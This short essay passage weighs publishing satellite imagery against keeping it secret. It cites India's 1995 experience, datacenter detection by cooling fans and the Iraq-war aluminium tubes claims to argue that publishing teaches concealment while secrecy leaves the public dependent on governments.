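Publishing images also teaches builders what to hide, as India's engineers probably learned after Washington showed them its evidence in 1995. Analysts who explain that they find datacenters by their cooling fans also show builders what to hide. But keeping the images secret would leave the public dependent on governments' accounts, which can mislead. Before the Iraq war, American officials described the aluminium tubes as if their experts all agreed about them, when they did not.
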